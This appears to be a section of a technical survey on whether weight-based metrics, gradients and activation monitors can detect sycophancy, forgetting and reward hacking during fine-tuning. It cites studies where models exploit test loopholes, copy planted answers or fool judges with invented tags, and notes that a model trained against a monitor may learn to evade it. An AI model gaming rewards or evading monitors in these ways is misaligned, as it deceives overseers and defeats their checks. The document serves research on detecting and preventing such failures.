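In a small experiment reported in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), an examiner identified sycophantic models without running them. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of Gemma 3 models with 270 million parameters. Every prompt contained a user's suggested answer. The models in each pair were trained on the same questions in the same order, one to answer correctly and the other to repeat the suggestion. After training, the sycophantic models agreed with the user every time, while the others accepted 16 to 23 per cent of wrong suggestions.

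Kundu then gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of both models in each pair and asked which model was sycophantic. Claude could analyse the matrices with code but could not run either model. It chose correctly in all six runs, two for each pair.

The size of the difference between the models did not help. Claude multiplied each attention head's value and output matrices together and translated the product into the model's vocabulary, which shows how strongly the head copies a token it attends to. In one model of each pair, late heads copied answer labels such as "A" or "3" much more strongly, and a model needs this copying to repeat a suggestion. The evidence therefore came from directions in the weights, interpreted using the model's vocabulary.

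Six out of six overstates the strength of this result. Claude named the same head in both runs on each pair, so there were only three independent tests, and guessing would pass all three one time in eight. In the earlier study that Kundu set out to replicate, GPT-6 Astra failed all four attempts at this task. Claude also knew that exactly one model in each pair was sycophantic, whereas a developer doesn't know whether a new checkpoint is. Copying a label is much simpler than flattering someone in free text. The models learned to copy labels through supervised tuning, so the experiment provides little evidence about how sycophancy appears in the weights when a reward encourages it.

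Fierro and Roger find a direction for a behaviour before looking for it. In their method, contrastive weight steering, they fine-tune a model twice on narrow data, once to produce the behaviour and once to produce its opposite. Subtracting one weight change from the other gives a direction for the behaviour:

D = ΔW₊ − ΔW₋

Adding or removing the weight direction D changes the behaviour, and this has been used to reduce sycophancy. There is also preliminary evidence that such directions can reveal worrying traits as they emerge during training. The singular values of D don't show which way it changes the behaviour, because −D has the same singular values but should have the opposite effect. The method needs examples of the behaviour for the two small fine-tunes, so it suits failures that a developer already expects.

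### A negative result from seven adapters

Paul's pilot tested sycophancy by giving 15 scenarios to the three healthy adapters and the four trained on inverted harmlessness preferences. The test's AUC for telling the altered adapters from the healthy ones was 0.083, which is equivalent to ranking one of the 12 pairs of healthy and altered adapters correctly.

The behavioural test failed, but the layer-by-layer classifier described earlier did separate the altered adapters from the healthy ones. The altered adapters had learned to prefer harmful answers, and their training was not meant to make them sycophantic. If the test measured sycophancy properly, they had become less sycophantic than the healthy ones, and a developer who used the classifier to detect sycophancy would have flagged the wrong adapters.

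The sample is too small to support a stronger conclusion, since a random ordering of seven adapters would score at least this badly about 6 per cent of the time. Paul also had no working sycophantic adapter to test, because the four steering adapters meant to be sycophantic in the main experiment were among those that produced nonsense. Paul notes that no public preference dataset cleanly separates agreeableness from honesty, which makes a proper test hard to build.

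Measuring sycophancy during reinforcement learning is itself difficult. *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, a Stanford course report by Carneiro, compared a language-model judge's deference score with an activation measure from layer 20. The two measures disagreed about the same responses, and did so across random seeds. A weight metric could therefore appear to track sycophancy under one measure but not the other.

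### Abilities that fade while the singular values stay still

Loss of capability is better studied. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* uses the card game described earlier, in which a model combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A model that has learned arithmetic should do well under either rule.

Accuracy under the changed rule rose early in supervised tuning and then declined. Loss on new hands under the original rule kept falling, so a developer relying on an ordinary validation set would have missed the decline in accuracy. Later reinforcement learning restored much of the lost accuracy but usually didn't raise it above its earlier peak. The first two rows below come from an earlier version of the work, by Jin and colleagues. For the last two, the researchers tuned Qwen models on general reasoning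 data and averaged scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics.

| Model and test | Best supervised checkpoint | End of supervised tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 11 billion parameters, changed card rule | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion, changed card rule | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |
| Qwen, 7 billion, six benchmarks | 55.3% | 51.1% | 54.6% |
| Qwen, 3 billion, six benchmarks | 46.4% | 42.0% | 43.6% |

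To find out what had changed in the weights, the researchers swapped parts of the models fine-tuned on the card game. They gave the model from the end of supervised tuning the singular values of the best checkpoint but kept its own singular directions. Accuracy hardly changed under either rule. It also hardly changed when they gave the model from the end of reinforcement learning the singular values from the start of that stage. Restoring the old directions while keeping the new singular values changed accuracy much more.

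The first result is strong evidence against using the spectrum of the full weights to detect this kind of loss. The second adds less than it seems to. The earlier matrix is U₀Σ₀V₀ᵀ, where Σ₀ holds the singular values and U₀ and V₀ hold the directions. If the later singular values, Σ₁, are nearly the same as Σ₀, then U₀Σ₁V₀ᵀ is nearly the earlier matrix. Restoring all the directions therefore practically restores the earlier model, so its behaviour was bound to return.

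In the Llama model, restoring only the directions of the first 10 and last 5 layers, or only the 768 strongest and 1,024 weakest directions, brought back ability under the changed rule. A monitor that tracked only a few leading directions could miss some of the directions involved. The Qwen model was much less sensitive, so the pattern may not carry over to other models.

The researchers also tried to prevent the loss of capability. Before each update, they removed the part of the gradient that would alter the strongest directions on either the input or the output side. In preliminary results, the model kept more of its ability under the changed rule, and its accuracy under the original rule was similar. This supports the idea that rotation contributes to the loss of capability.

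Rotation is still hard to use as a warning sign. In the example matrix that Jin and colleagues plot, supervised tuning and reinforcement learning rotated the singular directions by nearly the same angles, although ability fell in one stage and recovered in the other. A developer would need to know whether the directions were rotating towards a good checkpoint or away from it, and identifying a good checkpoint requires an evaluation.

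Most of the damage in these experiments happened during supervised tuning. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* also finds that reinforcement learning can reduce performance on unfamiliar tasks when it starts from a model that isn't competent enough at the training task. That would be a better test case for a monitor, but the experiments that swapped singular values and directions used only models that had supervised tuning first.

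### Intruder dimensions

Forgetting is easier to see in the weights of some adapters. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular directions of weight matrices before and after tuning. Full fine-tuning left the leading directions recognizable, but low-rank adapters often added strong directions that resembled none of the old ones, which the researchers call intruder dimensions.

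To count intruders, they take the ten leading output directions of the tuned matrix (the starting weights plus the adapter) and compute the cosine of each with every output direction of the starting matrix. A direction is an intruder if its highest cosine is below a chosen threshold. This can happen even though the starting directions form a complete perpendicular set, because a new direction can be spread thinly among them. In 4,096 dimensions, a direction equally close to all 4,096 starting directions has a cosine of 1/64, or about 0.016, with each.

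The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, at several learning rates and counted intruders during training. The count had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting, which they measured as loss on text like the model's original training data. In 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models tuned on code or mathematics, the correlation was 0.59. The count had no significant relation to accuracy on the new task in either case. An intruder count can therefore provide information about forgetting that accuracy on the new task does not.

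Longer training and higher learning rates could raise both intruders and forgetting, so the correlation alone doesn't show that intruders cause forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this by scaling down the strongest intruder in each matrix. In a Llama 2 model tuned on mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30 per cent of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1 per cent. Scaling down an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is the best evidence in this area that a feature computed from weights is connected to lost ability. The researchers recommend using it as a test that needs no data, choosing the adapter with fewer intruders when two do equally well on the new task.

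The test works only for comparisons of that kind. Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruders, yet it usually caused more forgetting than adapters did, so a model with a count of zero has often still lost some capability. The count also depends on settings such as the adapter's rank and scaling factor.

Counting intruders may also be unsuitable for reinforcement learning. In the 3,000-update RLVR run described earlier, the total update was about 0.33% of the size of the weights. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, that gives an update with a Frobenius norm of about 0.27. Even if the entire update formed one new direction, its singular value would be about a tenth of the noise edge, which is 2.56, so it could not become one of the ten leading directions. Adapters trained at much higher learning rates might still produce intruders under reinforcement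 learning, but Shuttleworth and colleagues studied only supervised tuning.

### Stable rank as a sign of overfitting

Intruder dimensions depend on direction as well as strength. A personal blog post, *Stable Rank as an Overfitting Signature in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, proposes a simpler signal, stable rank, which depends only on the shape of ΔW's spectrum. It argues that a model memorizing its training examples increasingly concentrates its update in a few directions, so stable rank should fall towards 1.

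The post proposes an experiment on Pythia, a family of small open models, with sizes from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. It would compare adapters trained by DPO with adapters trained to predict the next token. The first hypothesis is that DPO gives a lower stable rank when training loss has converged to a comparable level. The second is that stable rank under DPO keeps falling once validation loss has begun to rise. The post reports no measurements, so it is not evidence that the metric works.

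Results described earlier make the proposal doubtful. Cai and colleagues' comparison of training methods agrees with the first hypothesis, but effective rank hardly changed in Zhang and colleagues' DPO run. Paul's 600-step adapter had a nearly normal stable rank even though its behaviour had diverged most. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that the effective rank of an update did not explain the differences in behaviour between adapters and full fine-tuning.

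The experiment's control is also flawed, because its stable rank can't collapse. The control trains only the model's bias terms, which add a fixed vector to a layer's output. A vector's stable rank is always 1, the lowest possible value. Finding a collapse only in the adapters therefore wouldn't show that it reflects the geometry of the matrix updates, though the post suggests it would. A better control would train adapters for equally long on enough new data that they don't overfit.

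### Size, shape and direction

The table sorts the evidence by the property of the weights it concerns and the kind of training that produced it.

| Failure | Evidence | Property of the weights | Measured during preference tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Noël's edits | Strength of one leading direction | No, in finished models |
| Sycophancy | Kundu's three pairs | Direction; size was uninformative | No, after supervised tuning |
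| Lost ability under a changed rule | Swapped singular values and directions | Direction | No, mainly supervised tuning; reinforcement learning restored the ability |
| Forgetting in adapters | Intruder dimensions | Direction and strength together | No, supervised tuning |
| Overfitting | Pythia proposal | Shape | Planned for DPO, without reported results |

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper measured loss of capability during RLHF but did not analyse the weights. The most useful next experiment would be to save checkpoints from such a run and test whether restoring earlier singular values or directions recovers the lost scores. It would also include checking whether the same change in the weights appears in a run whose scores don't fall.

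## Whether spectral metrics could serve as monitors during training

The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025) provides a practical example of monitoring with a spectral metric. The team ran WeightWatcher on each checkpoint from different phases of preference tuning for Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters.

### The Bielik team's use of WeightWatcher

The team used DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO that adds a penalty whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. Ordinary DPO depends only on the gap between two answers, so it can make both less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. Training took 3,800 steps with 64 comparisons each, or about 3.4 passes through 72,000 comparisons. Many of the DPO runs described earlier peaked after a quarter of a pass, so overoptimization was a real possibility.

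Ociepa and colleagues write that WeightWatcher helped them find layers with too much or too little training, adjust the training, and choose models. But in describing this monitoring, they don't compare alpha with benchmark scores or name a checkpoint that they rejected because of it. Alpha may also have varied very little. At their learning rate of 0.0000007, a weight of 0.02 would typically change by about 0.2 per cent over the whole run if its updates were randomly positive or negative.

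The decisions they explain in detail rest on benchmarks. During pre-training, they scored checkpoints on Polish and English tests using separate machines, and found that a decline was rarely reversible. After preference tuning, they merged three models from different phases of the run, and chose the merging method by its results on Polish benchmarks. They designed their preference data to teach a consistent style, including headings, bullet points and storytelling, and did not focus on safety. The run therefore provides no evidence about whether alpha can reveal sycophancy or reward hacking.

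### What a monitor has to do

A monitor is most useful if its warning comes before the true reward falls. In the MNIST experiment described earlier, alpha dropped below 2 just after test accuracy began to decline. A late warning still lets the developer return to an earlier checkpoint, but by then an ordinary evaluation would also reveal the problem.

The warning also has to improve on the easier signals discussed earlier, KL divergence and the size of ΔW, and on the step count, which is a stronger baseline than it may seem. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with loopholes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and 33 combinations of settings. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's answers exploited the loophole. Onset varied between runs with identical settings, so no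 fixed step is a safe place to stop. But five runs were enough to predict the median onset of five others with the same settings, with an average error of about 24 per cent.

They also built a simulator that tracks how often a model solves, hacks or fails each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the larger model's median onset of hacking before that model had started reinforcement learning. The prediction was off by about 11 per cent, or about 22 steps if hacking usually takes over around step 200. A spectral metric could still improve on this for an individual run, because the simulator predicts the onset for a typical run. The simulator also needs a program that recognizes the exploit in the earlier runs, so it cannot forecast an exploit that nobody has anticipated.

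A monitor should also work for models and training methods its designers did not use. The evidence so far is discouraging, since Paul's classifier had an AUC of 0.00 on adapters made by a method it wasn't trained on.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a developer has 100 checkpoints, of which five have hacked their reward, and a detector that catches 90 per cent of hacked checkpoints and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. On average, it flags 4.5 of the five hacked checkpoints and 9.5 of the 95 clean ones, so 32 per cent of its 14 alarms are real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 4.7 per cent for half of the alarms to be real, and to about 0.5 per cent for nine in ten to be real.

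A monitor with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms when hacking is rare, because AUC doesn't depend on how common hacking is. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compared answers to the same prompts at successive checkpoints of GPT-2-sized models tuned with PPO and DPO. It counted a change as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while a judge model's score fell. A simple classifier predicted these changes from measurements at the earlier checkpoint, with an AUC of 0.82. It caught 79 per cent of the hacking in the test data, but only 17 per cent of its alarms were correct, because hacking made up 6.6 per cent of the cases. These figures imply about 30 correct alarms and 150 false ones.

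Checking a run repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If a clean run has 50 checkpoints, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 99.5 per cent. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so their errors are not independent. Even so, a developer needs to know the false-alarm rate for a whole run as well as for a single checkpoint. Checking many matrices has a similar effect. A model with 32 layers and seven matrices in each has 224 matrices, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per matrix would produce an average of about two false alarms per clean checkpoint.

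### Where the threshold comes from

A spectral metric needs a threshold before it can serve as an alarm. Some thresholds come from theory, such as an alpha of 2 or Gupta's noise edge, but none of these marks the point where reward hacking begins, so a developer has to set the threshold by checking how the metric behaves in runs whose outcomes are already known.

Choosing an alarm threshold can take many runs. One simple method is to record a metric's highest value in each of n clean runs and set the threshold at the largest of these. If the next clean run is like the others, it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding the threshold. Limiting false alarms to 5 per cent of clean runs therefore takes 19 clean runs, and someone has to evaluate all 19 on held-out prompts to confirm that they are clean. To measure how many hacked runs the alarm catches, the developer also needs runs in which evaluations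 showed the true reward falling.

Calibration therefore only moves held-out evaluation to an earlier stage, which helps little with a very large run that the developer will do only once.

Researchers can sometimes get labels with less effort by taking them from the training data. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained some adapters only on ordinary instructions and others only on examples of reward hacking. It calibrated an activation monitor on these two groups, then tested it on adapters trained on mixtures with 5 to 90 per cent hacking examples. A developer could calibrate a spectral metric in the same way. But these adapters learned to hack from demonstrations, so the resulting threshold might not suit a model that discovers an exploit through its reward.

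*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) describes a monitor calibrated without hacked runs. A separate language model wrote solutions to coding problems that either exploited the tests, considered an exploit but rejected it, or were honest. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran this text through gpt-oss-20b, which rarely hacked, and trained a small network to recognize exploitation from the model's activations. They later used reinforcement learning to teach a version of the model to hack. Without adjustment, the monitor flagged every hacked response among 553 from this version. It also flagged 14 that fixed rules had labelled clean, although ten of these contained exploit-related reasoning.

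A spectral metric cannot use this shortcut, because running text through a model doesn't change its weights. The nearest equivalent would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the text, as Fierro and Roger do with their contrasting examples, and look for the resulting direction in later checkpoints. Both approaches require the developer to anticipate the exploit. Ustaomeroglu and Qu, for example, knew which loopholes their coding environment had.

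### KL divergence and reward-model uncertainty

KL divergence is the usual signal to monitor during preference tuning, and it requires no labels. But it measures only how far the policy has moved, and Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with little effect on KL.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) identify a more extreme failure in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Every learned reward contains some error, and if large errors are too common (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. Loosening the KL penalty lets the best policy become ever more useful when large errors are rare enough (a light-tailed distribution).

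To see how KL can miss this, imagine a policy that behaves like the starting model except that it gives answers with a reward error of at least M with probability ε, where the starting model gives them with a much smaller probability p. The KL divergence between the two is

ε ln(ε/p) + (1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/(1 − p))

and the average reward rises by at least about εM. Suppose the errors have a heavy tail, with p = 1/M². If M is 10,000 and ε is 0.01, the reward rises by about 100, but KL is only 0.13. If M is 1,000,000 and ε is 0.001, the reward rises by about 1,000 and KL falls to 0.02. With a light tail, where p = e^−M, the same gain of 100 would require a KL of about 100.

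In practice, this danger may be limited. Kwa and colleagues measured open reward models and found that their errors were consistent with a light-tailed distribution. A program that awards only one or zero cannot be off by a large amount, and a developer would probably notice an extremely high average reward. KL can still fail in less extreme cases, as it did in the earlier runs with the planted problem ID.

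The reward model's uncertainty might show when the policy has moved into a region where the reward scores are unreliable. Abahana estimated this uncertainty by scoring the same answer several times with random parts of the reward model switched off and measuring the spread. It had one of the smallest coefficients in the early-warning classifier, and higher uncertainty predicted slightly less hacking once the other measurements were included. The judge's previous score had the largest coefficient, perhaps partly because a high score has more room to fall, so the classifier relied most on the kind of evaluation that a data-free metric would avoid.

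Abahana also examined PPO runs that subtracted a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward. In these runs, 10.9 per cent of changes counted as reward hacking, compared with 14.5 per cent without the subtraction. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 9.4 percentage points to a rise of 2.3, so the subtraction may have had no effect.

### Signals from gradients

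Gradients are closer to spectral metrics because they show how training would change the weights. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector called GRIFT. For each answer, GRIFT uses small adapters in five layers to compute the gradient that would make the answer more likely, then compresses that gradient into a vector of length 1. It sorts the vectors into two clusters. A person then inspects the 16 answers nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the hacks, though in the experiments a language model did this.

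GRIFT had an F1 score of about 80 per cent on programming and logic problems, compared with about 60 per cent for the earlier method of cutting off a model's reasoning and forcing an answer. (F1 combines the share of hacked answers that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.) On mathematics problems with the planted ID, GRIFT worked from the earliest checkpoints, before hacking took over at around step 20. It became less reliable once hacks made up more than 90 per cent of answers, because its clustering method tends to produce groups of similar size.

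ΔW is roughly a sum of thousands of such gradients, weighted by how well each answer scored. GRIFT examines each gradient separately, before training combines them. This may be why it can pick out a minority of hacked answers that would be hard to find in ΔW.

An imperfect detector of this kind can already be useful. Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning early, sampled answers that had earned the reward, used GRIFT to filter out likely hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. True accuracy in mathematics rose from 30.5 to 37.1 per cent, compared with 32.0 per cent after fine-tuning on a random selection of answers and 48.4 per cent after training without the loophole. On programming problems, filtering with GRIFT raised true accuracy from 19.6 to 23.3 per cent, while random selection lowered it to 15.9 per cent.

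The overall size of the gradient takes less extra computation to track, since training software often calculates it anyway. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the reward, where a trivial change to an answer greatly changes its score. They trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, with another language model judging its answers. The gradient grew as the model began to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

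The increase in gradient size coincided with the hacking, so it may not give an early warning. It can also occur in healthy training. In another run by Ackermann and colleagues, the gradient spiked each time they reset the reference model used for the KL penalty, yet resetting it produced better policies than keeping it fixed. Wang, Pham and colleagues found no clear difference in gradient size between hacked and honest answers. The two groups' results are compatible, because Wang, Pham and colleagues measured the gradient of each answer separately, whereas Ackermann and colleagues measured the gradient of the whole training objective.

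Ackermann and colleagues mainly use the gradient to prevent hacking, by subtracting a multiple of its squared size from the training objective. This steers the policy away from sharp peaks. The table shows true accuracy after training against a language-model judge.

| Training | Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% |
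| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

They warn that a reward can also have broad, flat peaks in the wrong places, in which case a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. Copying a planted answer may be an example, because it earns the reward on every problem. Gradient regularization only delayed the collapse in Deng, Huang and colleagues' experiment with that loophole.

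Other signals come from the model's activations and answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues survey work in which the total size of the activations in the policy's final layer fell sharply during reward hacking. Measuring this adds almost no computation. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a new reward model to tell a tuned model's answers from the starting model's. They break its score into features and look for those that are unusually strong in a few known hacks. This method detected hacked answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, against 0.58 to 0.79 for a threshold on the proxy reward, but it requires examples of the failure. Training a model against any of these signals can make the signal less reliable, because the model may learn to hack in ways the signal doesn't detect.

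### A decisive test

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a setting that would suit a test of spectral metrics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against a language-model judge and added a bonus whenever an answer had a planted feature, such as self-praise. They recorded the judge's score with and without the bonus, which shows when the two diverge. Hacking occurred in six of the eight combinations of task and feature, starting between steps 68 and 478.

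Planting the loophole in the judge lets clean and hacked runs use the same prompts and differ only in the bonus. This avoids a flaw in Deng, Huang and colleagues' comparison, in which only the hacked model's prompts contained the answers. Runs in which the bonus is available but the model never discovers it would be even more informative, because they would also have the same reward function as the hacked runs.

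The researchers would need many random seeds. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 5 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms in 59 clean runs, so about 60 clean runs with no alarm would be good evidence that the rate is below 5 per cent. Adding 30 hacked runs would bring the total to 90. The runs in *SimHack* took about 28 GPU-hours on average, so the whole experiment would take about 2,500 GPU-hours. A large judge model would require additional compute.

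The clean and hacked checkpoints should also match in KL divergence and in the size of ΔW, so that a metric cannot tell them apart by measuring distance alone. Researchers could pair each hacked checkpoint with a clean one that has nearly the same values of both, and exclude unmatched checkpoints from this comparison.

Researchers should choose the metrics, matrices and thresholds in advance, using separate runs for calibration. Ten metrics computed for seven matrices in each of 36 layers would give 2,520 candidates. If none were related to hacking, about 126 would still appear significant at the 5 per cent level by chance.

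The people computing the metrics should receive only the weights, and should submit the step of every alarm before anyone reveals the true rewards. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested other detectors in a similar way. They gave an AI agent the prompts, answers and visible scores from the six hacked runs, but withheld the scores that excluded the bonus. The agent's estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The agent had the complete log, so the experiment didn't test whether it could give a warning in time. The comparison also included no clean runs, so it didn't measure false alarms.

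A spectral monitor would have to decide at each checkpoint without seeing later ones. Its lead time is

lead time = step at which the true reward peaks − step of the alarm

so an alarm at step 170 before a peak at step 200 gives 30 steps of warning. An alarm that always goes off at the first step would have an excellent lead time, so researchers must measure lead time and false alarms at the same threshold. They should do the same for step count, the size of ΔW and KL divergence. The spectral metric would succeed only if it outperformed these signals or improved a combination of them.

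A test of a spectral monitor should have access to the true reward for each prompt as well as the average. In 3 of the 12 settings that Abahana examined, average scores at successive checkpoints showed no reward hacking, even though answers to some individual prompts did. If a spectral metric flagged such a case, a test based only on averages would wrongly count it as a false alarm.

The last stage would apply the same thresholds to a training method and model family not used in calibration. A metric calibrated on GRPO might fail on PPO, but it could still be useful to a developer who always trains with GRPO.

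### How much proof each use requires

A metric that has not passed every part of this test could still help a developer who can evaluate only some checkpoints choose which ones. In the earlier example, evaluating the 14 flagged checkpoints would find 4.5 of the five hacked ones on average, compared with 0.7 for 14 chosen at random. Each false alarm would lead to only one unnecessary evaluation. The developer should still evaluate some unflagged checkpoints at random to catch other failures and estimate how many hacked checkpoints the metric misses. Abahana recommends a similar role for the early-warning classifier, "triage, not certification".

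Stopping a run automatically requires stronger evidence. If 32 per cent of alarms are real, stopping makes sense only when letting a hacked run continue does more than about twice as much harm as stopping a clean one. Usually the developer can do better by pausing the run and evaluating the checkpoint before deciding. Automatic stopping matters most when a delay could cause harm that restoring an earlier checkpoint can't undo, such as when an agent in training can act on real computer systems. Trusted-direction projection needs no alarm because it restricts every update, but it needs clean data.

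Certifying a model requires the most evidence, because the developer must rely on the absence of an alarm. In the example, 86 checkpoints raise no alarm, and on average 0.5 of them, or about 0.6 per cent, are hacked. But this figure depends on the detector catching 90 per cent of hacks, which calibration can establish only for known kinds. If a new exploit had no effect on the metric, the detector would flag hacked and clean checkpoints at the same 10 per cent rate. Of the 90 checkpoints left unflagged, 4.5 would be hacked, which is 5 per cent, the same share as among all the checkpoints.
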